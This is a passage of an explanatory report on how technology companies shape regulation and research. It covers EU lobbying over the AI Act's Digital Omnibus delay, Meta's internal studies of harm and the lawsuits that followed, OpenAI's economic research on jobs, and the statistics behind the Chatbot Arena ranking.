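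The drafters may have had a good reason. Discrimination depends heavily on how someone uses a model, and the Act's high-risk rules were supposed to deal with hiring and lending, but the EU later postponed those rules.

Civil society groups had mixed views of how the Code of Practice was drafted. The European Writers' Council, which took part, called the process flawed and favourable to industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that other participants praised the process for its openness but found it too fast and too technical to follow. A charity with one policy officer could attend the same meeting as Google and still be unable to respond to the next draft in time.

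The industry's lobbying also sometimes failed. Companies pressed for a delay to the Act, but the Commission said in July 2025 that this would not happen "at this time", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The rules for general-purpose models took effect that August. Meta refused to sign the code of practice, which suggests that it had not got what it wanted.

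### The Digital Omnibus

Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems after all. The proposal was part of its "Digital Omnibus" of 19 November 2025, a package of amendments to EU rules on data and AI that it presented as simplification.

By then the industry was spending more on lobbying in Brussels than ever. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) puts the digital industry's yearly lobbying budget at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. Over the same period, the number of full-time-equivalent tech lobbyists rose from 699 to 890, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. Euronews reported that Meta spent €10 million and that Microsoft and Apple spent €7 million each. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby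 League* (2026) gives a lower total of €73 million for the 23 biggest tech spenders, because it leaves out organisations that declare less than €1 million. All these figures come from the lobbyists' own declarations.

In the first half of 2025, large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament, according to *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025). That is about three meetings every working day. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that AI was the most common subject. Across all industries, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had 16% of meetings with commissioners' closest staff, down from 22% under the previous Commission.

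While preparing the Omnibus, the Commission also held five "reality check" workshops. LobbyControl counted 138 attendees, of which 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. The officials heard very little from anyone the rules were meant to protect. Workshops on compliance costs naturally attract the companies that pay them, but such an imbalance can produce information capture even if every company tells the truth.

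The Parliament approved a revised version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. The campaign groups had compared the Commission's proposals with requests in earlier industry papers, and the final text shows how much of each request became law.

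| Provision | AI Act, 2024 | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Law, July 2026 | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | After standards are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted at least 12 months after standards or guidance; Meta wanted a pause |
| Systems in high-risk fields that a company judges harmless enough to exempt | Company must list them in a public database | No listing | Listing required, with less detail | DigitalEurope and Dot Europe |
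| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | High-risk systems only, if strictly necessary | All systems, if necessary | All systems, if strictly necessary | Google and the Information Technology Industry Council |

The trade associations DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and the CCIA all have large US technology companies as members. The CCIA also campaigns for pre-emption in the United States.

The database is the best evidence of both the industry's influence and its limits. The Act lets a company decide for itself that its system is exempt, and the database listing lets outsiders see that it has done so. Late standards did not justify abolishing the listing, yet the Commission proposed this, exactly as the two associations had requested. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that governments and the Parliament then restored it. But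 they removed two items from the form, including the short summary of why the company considers its system exempt. Regulators can still ask for the full reasoning, but journalists and rejected applicants can't read even the summary.

The law is also stricter than the old one in places. It bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. It gives the Commission's AI Office the power to inspect premises and impose fines when a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, or puts AI into a very large online platform. Companies whose image or text generators were already on sale got four months to start marking their output as artificial, where the Commission had proposed six. These are the main dates now in force:

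| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual sexual images; marking of output from older generators |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education (16 months later than planned) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys (12 months later) |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

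### Why Europe delayed

The official reason for the delay is that the EU was not ready. The technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance were late, as were the guidance and many of the national enforcement authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the delay inevitable because hardly anyone could have met the August 2026 deadline.

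This explanation is strong, and it would hold even if no lobbyist had asked for more time. Birhane and colleagues also cite investigations that found outsized industry influence over EU standards, but influence over what a standard requires doesn't show that companies delayed it. The final law also sets fixed dates, although the trade associations had asked for a start date that moved with the standards. Under their proposal, any further delay to the standards would have postponed the duties again.

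Some critics think the EU conceded too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made cosmetic changes and delayed the deadlines. If Raposo is right, companies will face the same difficult duties in December 2027 and will ask for another delay. Meta has already told the Irish government, which chairs the Council in the second half of 2026, that the Omnibus "falls significantly short".

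Governments had their own economic reasons to simplify EU rules. In a September 2024 report for the Commission on Europe's weak growth, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi named the AI Act and data protection law among the obstacles. The Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) traces the Commission's later promise to cut red tape partly to Draghi's advice on closing the innovation gap with competitors. National leaders also asked for simplification, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ten packages that followed, on subjects from farming to defence. AI companies can't have caused all of this, although other industries lobbied hard for the parts that affected them.

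Companies lobbying for changes to the AI Act appealed to the idea of a race with the United States and China. Meta asked for a pause so that the EU would not risk "falling behind in the global AI race". Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* reports that OpenAI wrote that the volume of EU rules posed an "existential challenge" to the bloc's future. This argument is odd coming from American companies, which would presumably benefit if Europe fell behind. A simpler explanation is that both companies sell in Europe and would have to pay to comply.

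The argument is also weaker for companies than for governments. The AI Act binds anyone who sells in the EU, so European and American developers face the same rules there. As the example of the three labs showed, a rule that covers every competitor equally gives none of them much reason to fight it. Governments, however, compete for investment and for companies like Mistral, and no EU law can bind Washington or Beijing. A minister who fears losing a data centre to Texas has a reason to loosen the rules even if no European company is losing customers because of them.

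European companies also used the argument. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group, complained that the Act's unclear risk categories created uncertainty. It was also backing €150 billion of a €200 billion investment plan that the Commission had announced, which gave officials a strong reason to listen. Yet according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that Europe's main problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation.

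The US government added more direct pressure. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said the company would seek President Trump's help when it felt EU regulation discriminated against it. Virkkunen denied that the Omnibus was a response to US pressure, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission accused of massive rollback of digital protections*. But in March 2026 the Commission's president postponed a €1 billion fine against Google under a different law, reportedly to avoid US retaliation.

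Nobody can say how much of the 16-month delay is due to lobbying, because so many other causes also favoured a delay. Better records would help. The Good Lobby's *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation?* reports that one Danish ministry confirmed it had held meetings but said it had taken no minutes. So far, the delay is weak evidence of capture, because regulators were not ready and this would probably have caused a delay anyway. The Commission's attempt to abolish the listing is stronger evidence of influence, but the attempt failed.

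### What one job applicant can do

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists "employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement" among the uses of AI covered by the postponed duties. Suppose a software company starts selling a tool in October 2026 that ranks job applicants. The tool was trained on records of past employees, most of them men, and slightly lowers women's scores. In January 2027 a woman applies for a job, the tool ranks her 40th, and the employer interviews the top 20.

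Under the original dates, the software company would have had to check its data for bias, document how the tool works, build in automatic logging and design the tool so a person could oversee it. The employer would have had to tell her it was using the tool. Under the new dates, the AI Act requires none of this before December 2027.

She can still rely on national laws against sex discrimination, which apply whatever technology an employer uses. But one rejection proves little, so she would need to know how the tool ranked hundreds of other people. She can also ask for her personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cite an estimate by the privacy group noyb that companies fail to respect 90% of such requests.

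The GDPR also restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2024 the Italian data protection authority used this rule to fine a subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo €5 million, after its software had assigned work and dismissed couriers according to their ratings. The rule might apply to the employer in the example even if a manager made the final choice, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But the applicant would have to find out about the ranking, then probably go to court over a job she might not have got anyway. The Commission has also proposed loosening this rule in the data half of the Omnibus.

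The AI Act includes a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, and the new law did not change that article. But the new law postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before December 2027.

For this tool, the wait could be much longer than 16 months. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, so moving the start date also moved the exemption's cut-off. Under the old timetable, a tool launched in October 2026 would have had to comply from its first day. Now the company can keep selling the same version after December 2027 without ever checking it for bias. Many software companies update their products often enough to lose the exemption, but a company that wants to keep it has a reason to launch early and change the product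 as little as possible.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that the delay leaves people without the promised protections for longer. We don't know how much harm this will do, because nobody has measured how many applicants such tools wrongly reject. The duties the EU postponed include the logs and bias checks that would help a regulator count these rejections.

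## Meta's research on the harms of its own platforms

Nobody has counted the applicants that hiring software wrongly rejects, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did study how its products affected people. It kept much of what it found private for years. Some of this research has since become public because employees leaked it or lawyers obtained it for trials. Social media is therefore one of the few areas where people can compare what a technology company knew about a harm with what it told the public.

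### What the documents contained

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress and journalists a large collection of internal documents. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that most of them thought Instagram helped or made no difference. The correction was fair, but a third of girls with body image issues is still a large number. The figure came from asking girls how they thought Instagram affected them, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

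According to a filing by US school districts that became public in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in a 2020 Meta study reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. It said the method was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they left it. Participants' beliefs can affect the results of such studies, since they know whether they have quit, but Meta could have published the result with a warning about this.

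At a federal trial in August 2026, a group of states accused Meta of playing down harms that its own research had documented. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, admitted at the trial that he had promoted new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing that few had adopted them in early tests, as Cutler (2026) reports in *Meta Platforms to pay up to USD18 billion*.

Other disclosures concern virtual reality (VR). In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), a researcher who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024 told a Senate subcommittee about surveys of its headset users. In one, 44% reported some harm in the previous three weeks. Rudeness was the most common, at 39%, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Sattizahn said that Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from the research because the answers were too "risky" to know. Sattizahn also said that when research in Germany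 found that children using the headsets had received sexual demands, Meta ordered the evidence erased. Cayce Savage, who led research on young people's safety in VR, also testified, and *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) calls Meta "uninterested" in listening to its users.

Meta said any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Sattizahn, in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), called the company's public response "dishonest, at best". Privacy could well explain deleting a recording of a child, but it doesn't explain why Meta would stop asking users about distress. However, Sattizahn's statement gives no sample sizes or question wording, so the survey percentages are hard to judge.

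### Influence without fraud

Suppressing a study is the simplest way for a company to limit what people know. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several other ways, most of which involve no fraud.

A company can publish the research that makes it look good and keep the rest private. Meta's researchers have published findings that Facebook helps people recover from grief and gets them to vote, and that its users with more friends live longer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that these findings may be true, but they are more suspicious of a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several leading accounts. Hate speech had risen during the protests of 2020 and then fallen on every platform, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues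 also know of no published Facebook study of an intervention that failed. If the company tried ten interventions and published only the one that seemed to work, outsiders would have no way to know.

The design of a study can also favour a company. Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on experiments about its platforms' effects on politics. Meta had to approve every design, and an independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". The collaborators cited the plans they had registered in advance as proof that they had hidden nothing. But it later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study. Meta had good reason to do this around an election regardless of the study, but the journals' reviewers needed to know because the experiments tested a platform with much less harmful content than usual.

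Funding sympathetic academics works more slowly, by helping them rise in their field. Meta's research blog lists more than 1,000 people who have received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta funding. The comparison is rough because one figure counts people and the other counts papers, and some grantees may have published nothing relevant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that most of the missing acknowledgments are due to lax habits and that few researchers meant to hide anything.

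Finally, a company can restrict the data that outsiders need. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from millions of Facebook profiles, Meta sharply limited researchers' access, citing privacy. Academics in a data-sharing programme called Social Science One then waited almost two years for their data. After publishing several papers, they learned that the data left out a large share of users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate.

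Privacy is a serious reason for caution after such a scandal, but it is also a convenient one for Meta. In a newer project, Meta agreed to give four academic teams data about teenagers' use of its platforms, but barred them from asking what content the teenagers saw. The teams therefore could not have found, as Meta's own staff had, that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image issues saw and 3.3% of what other teenagers saw.

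### One result, two standards

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from the election experiments. When people temporarily left the platform, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% (p = 0.015). If leaving had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large only 1.5% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one would normally count as significant.

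The researchers had tested many outcomes, however, and running many tests makes it likely that some results will look significant by luck. If a team runs 20 independent tests and there is no real effect on any outcome, the chance that at least one test will give p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The election researchers therefore corrected for the number of tests, which turned p = 0.015 into q = 0.076. If a team accepts every result with a q of up to 0.076, it should expect about 7.6% of those results to be false alarms. Because 0.076 is above 0.05, the researchers judged the fall in Trump votes not significant.

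This was proper practice. Without a correction, a study with 50 outcomes would almost always find some "harm", and a critic could build a headline on it. But a separate study by Meta's researchers, which looked for benefits to users' well-being, had accepted any result with p below 0.1. The verdict on the Trump result depends on which rule one applies:

| Rule | Figure to compare | Verdict on the Trump result |
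|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05, no correction | p = 0.015 | Significant |
| Below 0.1, no correction (the well-being study) | p = 0.015 | Significant |
| Below 0.05, corrected (the election study) | q = 0.076 | Not significant |
| Below 0.1, corrected | q = 0.076 | Significant |

The result would therefore have counted under the well-being study's threshold, even after the correction. If researchers use the lenient rule for benefits and the strict one for harms, they will report too many false benefits and miss too many real harms. Each paper might be defensible by itself, but anyone who reads them all will get too favourable a picture of the product.

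The example doesn't prove that Meta picked its rules to suit itself. Social scientists became much stricter about multiple tests between the well-being study in 2010 and the election paper in 2024, and the two papers had different authors. A change in the vote is also not obviously a harm, although a company would rather its platform didn't cause one. Whatever the motive, researchers should apply the same rule to welcome and unwelcome effects, and report the size of each effect with its margin of error. An effect can be real even if the result isn't statistically significant, and 2.6% is still the election experiment's best estimate.

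### How much harm, and to whom

Scientists disagree about how much social media harms the average teenager. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Other psychologists, including Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, objected that this measure combined social media with television, and boys with girls, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. Both sides relied on correlations, which may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

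Experiments can separate cause from effect, but most ask people to take only a short break from a platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that these breaks tend to understate the harm, because depression may build up over years and is unlikely to lift in a few weeks. A teenager who leaves Instagram may also still be affected by it through friends who use it. This argument seems right for slow harms, although a break might also exaggerate a harm if participants expect to feel better, as Meta said of its own 2020 study. Orben has since joined Bak-Coleman in calling for better methods.

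Even a correct average can hide large harms to a minority. Suppose social media raises the well-being of 90% of 20 million teenagers by 1 point on a 100-point scale, because they enjoy talking to their friends, and lowers that of the other 10% by 10 points. The average change is a loss of 0.1 points, which most studies would fail to detect, yet two million teenagers are much worse off.

There is some evidence for this kind of variation. In 2020 a Dutch team led by Ine Beyens surveyed 63 adolescents several times a day for a week. After scrolling through social media, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. The sample was tiny, and the study measured passing moods rather than illness. Meta's finding about eating disorder content is more worrying because it suggests that the teenagers most at risk also see the most harmful material. Some of them may seek it out,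 so the figures don't prove that the content caused their problems. A small average effect also doesn't prove that a badly affected minority exists. To find one, researchers need to know what individual teenagers saw, which Meta has withheld from outside teams.

### The trials

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether Meta and Google's YouTube had harmed one young woman, Kaley, who had used their platforms since childhood, rather than the platforms' average effect on users. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the jury found that both companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and were at fault for not warning users. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. Meta has appealed and maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app",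 according to *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless feeds because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what users post. New Mexico also sued Meta over harm to children. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that the judge compared Meta's effect on children to factory pollution and ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use, along with safeguards for its AI chatbots. But he concluded that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from changing Meta's algorithm or banning endless feeds, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

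| Case (2026) | Outcome | Amount | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley, Los Angeles (March) | Negligent design, failure to warn | $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million | Has appealed |
| New Mexico, child safety (March and August) | Misled consumers; public nuisance | $375 million, then $567 million | Says it will appeal |
| States' federal case, Oakland (August) | Settlement a week into the trial | Up to about $18 billion, including a separate deal with Texas | Denies wrongdoing |
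| New Mexico, Facebook privacy (October) | Misled users about privacy and moderation | $25 billion | Says it will appeal |

The two child safety judgments in New Mexico total $942 million. Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to the Associated Press article *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so the judgments equal less than six days of that profit.

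The October penalty shows one way to punish harm spread across many people. The jury counted more than 43 million violations of consumer law, so the penalty is about $580 for each one. Meta's lawyers objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican "heard or saw these statements, or was harmed by them", according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. A fixed penalty per violation avoids this problem because the state doesn't need to measure each person's loss. But the total may have little to do with the damage, and an appeal court could well reduce it.

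The states' settlement changes the products more than any of the verdicts do. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 am, which only a parent can lift. They will also be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed that Meta's algorithm has not personalised. The settlement therefore changes some features that the New Mexico judge thought he could not change. An outside auditor will report to the states, whereas auditors under the White House Accord report to a company's own board. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that the deal leaves Meta's advertising business intact, so Meta still has a reason to hold young people's attention.

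Competition shaped the terms. Meta (2026) says about $5.3 billion of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying matching sums, because teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". The concern is reasonable, but the condition also lets Meta make its rivals bear the same costs. Likewise, in the example of the three AI labs, a company had far more to fear from a rule that covered it alone than from one that also covered its rivals.

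Thousands of private lawsuits continue. At the end of October, Meta settled with the second of two teenagers whose claims were about to go to trial in Los Angeles, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Settlements bring money and changes sooner, but they cut short public testimony. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been expected to testify in Oakland before the states settled.

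### Seven years from a slide to a settlement

For Instagram, about seven years passed between Meta's private knowledge of the harm and binding limits. Managers had the body image slide in 2019, and the public learned of it in 2021. State attorneys general began investigating that year, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta*, and sued in 2023. Meta introduced more protective accounts for teenagers in 2024, and the states obtained binding limits in August 2026. In VR, disclosure alone took about eight years. Staff were worried by 2017 about children lying about their age to use the headsets, and the whistleblowers testified in 2025.

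Secrecy accounts for only about two of the seven years that correction took at Instagram. After Haugen's leak, the public knew that Meta had found a problem, but the problem took another five years to correct. Section 230, slow courts, unresolved science and the lack of new legislation from Congress all contributed to the delay. Meta's continued control of its data may have prolonged the scientific argument, but nobody can say by how much. The case therefore supports the claim that epistemic capture slows correction, but it also suggests that a leak alone does fairly little to speed it up. Most of the correction after the leak came through lawsuits, because they could force Meta to produce documents and threaten it with penalties.

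The leak may also have led Meta to learn less about harm. Sattizahn testified that after 2021 the company made researchers in sensitive areas submit their plans, data and reports to lawyers at every stage. Lawyers' involvement can also make research harder to obtain, since courts protect confidential legal advice. The federal judge who approved the states' settlement raised concerns about how Meta was handling that protection, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. A law that forced companies to publish their internal studies might also lead them to study harm less, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that companies could at least be required to disclose which experiments they run.

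The settlement instead creates an independent research foundation, to which Meta will give data from users who consent. This should help, although the teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those in the most trouble.

Smaller losses have received much less attention. Sattizahn also led research on Facebook Marketplace, where people buy and sell second-hand goods. In one survey, 0.5% of users reported a scam or counterfeit item in a month, which Sattizahn scales up to about 5 million people. Kaley's injuries were serious enough to justify a seven-week trial, but few of these users would sue over a fake pair of trainers. Neither the verdicts of 2026 nor the states' settlement compensates them.

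## Who measures AI: OpenAI's economists and the Chatbot Arena ranking

Lawsuits eventually forced Meta to hand over its research on teenagers. AI developers also do much of the research on their own products, including how chatbots affect jobs, and they can influence the public rankings that compare chatbots. Both give developers opportunities for epistemic capture.

### A resignation at OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist on its research team, had left in September, and at least one colleague had also left. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Cunningham described in a farewell message a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI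 preferred to publicise good news, such as an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

Cunningham was in a position to know, having co-written OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his profile on the website of his new employer, METR. But the public evidence is one leaked message and the accounts of unnamed people, four of them according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, and the news coverage does not identify any study that OpenAI suppressed. The allegation also became stronger as other outlets repeated it. eWeek wrote of a "tension", while Briefly described the team as acting like a "propaganda arm".

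Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left in 2024 because of limits on publishing. Brundage gave that as one of his reasons at the time, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He also wanted to be more independent and to work on problems that affect the whole industry, and he called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

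OpenAI denied suppressing anything. A spokesman said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, in 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. His remark could mean that OpenAI should propose remedies for the problems it finds. But if it means that researchers must wait for a remedy before publishing, the worst findings will be delayed the longest.

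The team's place in the company adds to the concern. Gizmodo reports that Chatterji answers to OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, who could influence the research simply by choosing its questions.

### The April 2026 jobs study

Four months after the WIRED story, OpenAI published a long study of the subject it had supposedly been avoiding. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 921 US occupations into four groups. About 18% of jobs are at relatively high risk of automation in the short term, 24% may lose some workers as their tasks change, 12% could grow, and 46% should see less immediate change. Richmond warns that these figures are not forecasts of job losses.

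The sorting depends on how much of the work AI could do, whether the job still needs a person, and how much more of the service customers would buy if it became cheaper. Economists call this last factor the price elasticity of demand, and it can determine whether the same technology adds or removes jobs in an occupation. Suppose AI reduces the labour needed for each unit of a service by 10%, and its price also falls by 10%. With an elasticity of −1.5, customers buy 15% more, so employment rises by about 3.5% (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035). With an elasticity of −0.5, they buy only 5% more, so employment falls by 5.5%.

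Richmond had no measured elasticities for most occupations, so he asked OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 to estimate them. The study acknowledges that the estimates are rough approximations but calls them largely consistent with published research. Its figures for teachers, however, are −0.3 to −0.45, about half the −0.72 it cites from a study in Wisconsin. The treatment of software developers is also puzzling. Richmond lists them among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should help them grow. Yet *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's website, gives them as an example of jobs that will reorganise, a group the study defines by demand that is not elastic enough.

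Richmond then compared what AI could do with what people use ChatGPT for. In the high-risk group, AI could in theory help with tasks that take up 90% of working time, but the measure of actual use was only 23.8%. The study matched consumer conversations to types of task, then checked whether each task appeared as often as its share of working time would suggest. It didn't observe users' occupations, but Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reported the 23.8% as how much workers in those jobs use AI. The study also left out business accounts, so it probably missed much of the use that matters most to employers.

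Still, the company does discuss job losses in this work, and the work's calm tone is close to what independent economists expect. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) cites a University of Chicago survey in which only 11% of leading economists agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next decade. A research team might well have reached the same conclusion whether or not it was biased.

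### Young workers

The weakest part of the April study is its comparison with the labour market. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three groups most exposed to AI, and by 0.6 points in the group that should see less immediate change. This seems to be evidence against the idea that AI is already putting people out of work.

But Richmond assigned unemployed people to their most recent occupation, and a graduate who has never worked doesn't have one. If a computer science graduate waited tables at university and now can't find a programming job, the study counts them as an unemployed waiter, probably in the less exposed group. The method can therefore hide a fall in the hiring of beginners, the harm that many researchers worry about most. OpenAI's summary concedes that the effects may appear first in hiring and entry-level work.

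Two independent studies in 2026 found that young people were faring worse in jobs more exposed to AI. In August, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Both results are consistent with employers keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer new people.

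Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Suppose hiring of young people fell by 12% in exposed jobs and by 10% in others. A weak economy could explain most of both falls, and AI would then account for perhaps two points of the 12. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in October the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment. The Stanford gap is large enough to take seriously, but researchers have not settled how much of it AI caused.

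Payroll and hiring records can answer many of these questions without OpenAI's help. But they can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring juniors are the ones that use AI most, because only AI companies know how much each business customer uses their products and for which tasks. Outsiders also can't see how often workers let a chatbot do a whole task rather than only ask it for advice. If three companies hold the evidence on whether AI replaces beginners or trains them, governments have to ask those companies for it.

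### Access on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI has since shared more of its data. In October 2026 it released downloadable figures on how consumers in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity (OpenAI, *ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, 2026). Anyone can now use these figures to compare countries over time, but not to compare employers.

The company's research exchange, which began in June, goes further. Each project gets a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant and access to approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement. According to OpenAI's request for proposals (2026), researchers keep their independence in design and analysis but must share interim findings and put any publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". The review covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are normal, but a review for "context"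 could lead to a useful correction or to pressure to soften a conclusion, and the published terms don't specify who decides when OpenAI and the researchers disagree.

The first 14 projects, which OpenAI lists on its website, involve economists from Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley who have reputations to protect and would probably complain in public if OpenAI blocked a paper. It is more likely that researchers who want access next year will choose questions that won't annoy the company. Meta's academic partners worked under a similar kind of permission.

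AI companies are also hiring economists. Exame reports that Anthropic has recruited Anton Korinek, one of the most cited economists working on AI, and Google DeepMind has recruited Alex Imas from the University of Chicago. Senior researchers at such companies can earn up to $925,000 a year. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, has said he hopes the companies don't want economists merely to promote their views. The companies may have good reasons to hire them, since they have better data than any university. But each economist who joins leaves one fewer independent expert to check the results.

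tportal's *OpenAI tvrdi*, an account of a *Financial Times* interview, notes that some academics accuse OpenAI of publishing selectively, and that Chatterji answered that its economists are getting steadily better data. This doesn't address the complaint, because a company can select from good data as easily as from bad. OpenAI could answer it by listing every economic study it starts, much as Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest for platforms' experiments.

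### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models by popularity. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Investors and journalists follow the ranking closely, and news stories sometimes report where a new model places.

The site can't simply count wins, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sport. Each AI model gets a strength, and if A has strength a and B has strength b, then

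P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

A computer finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A beats model B in two thirds of their contests, and B beats model C in two thirds of theirs. A is then twice as strong as B and four times as strong as C, so it should beat C 80% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. The site converts these strengths into points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 15 points means about 52%.

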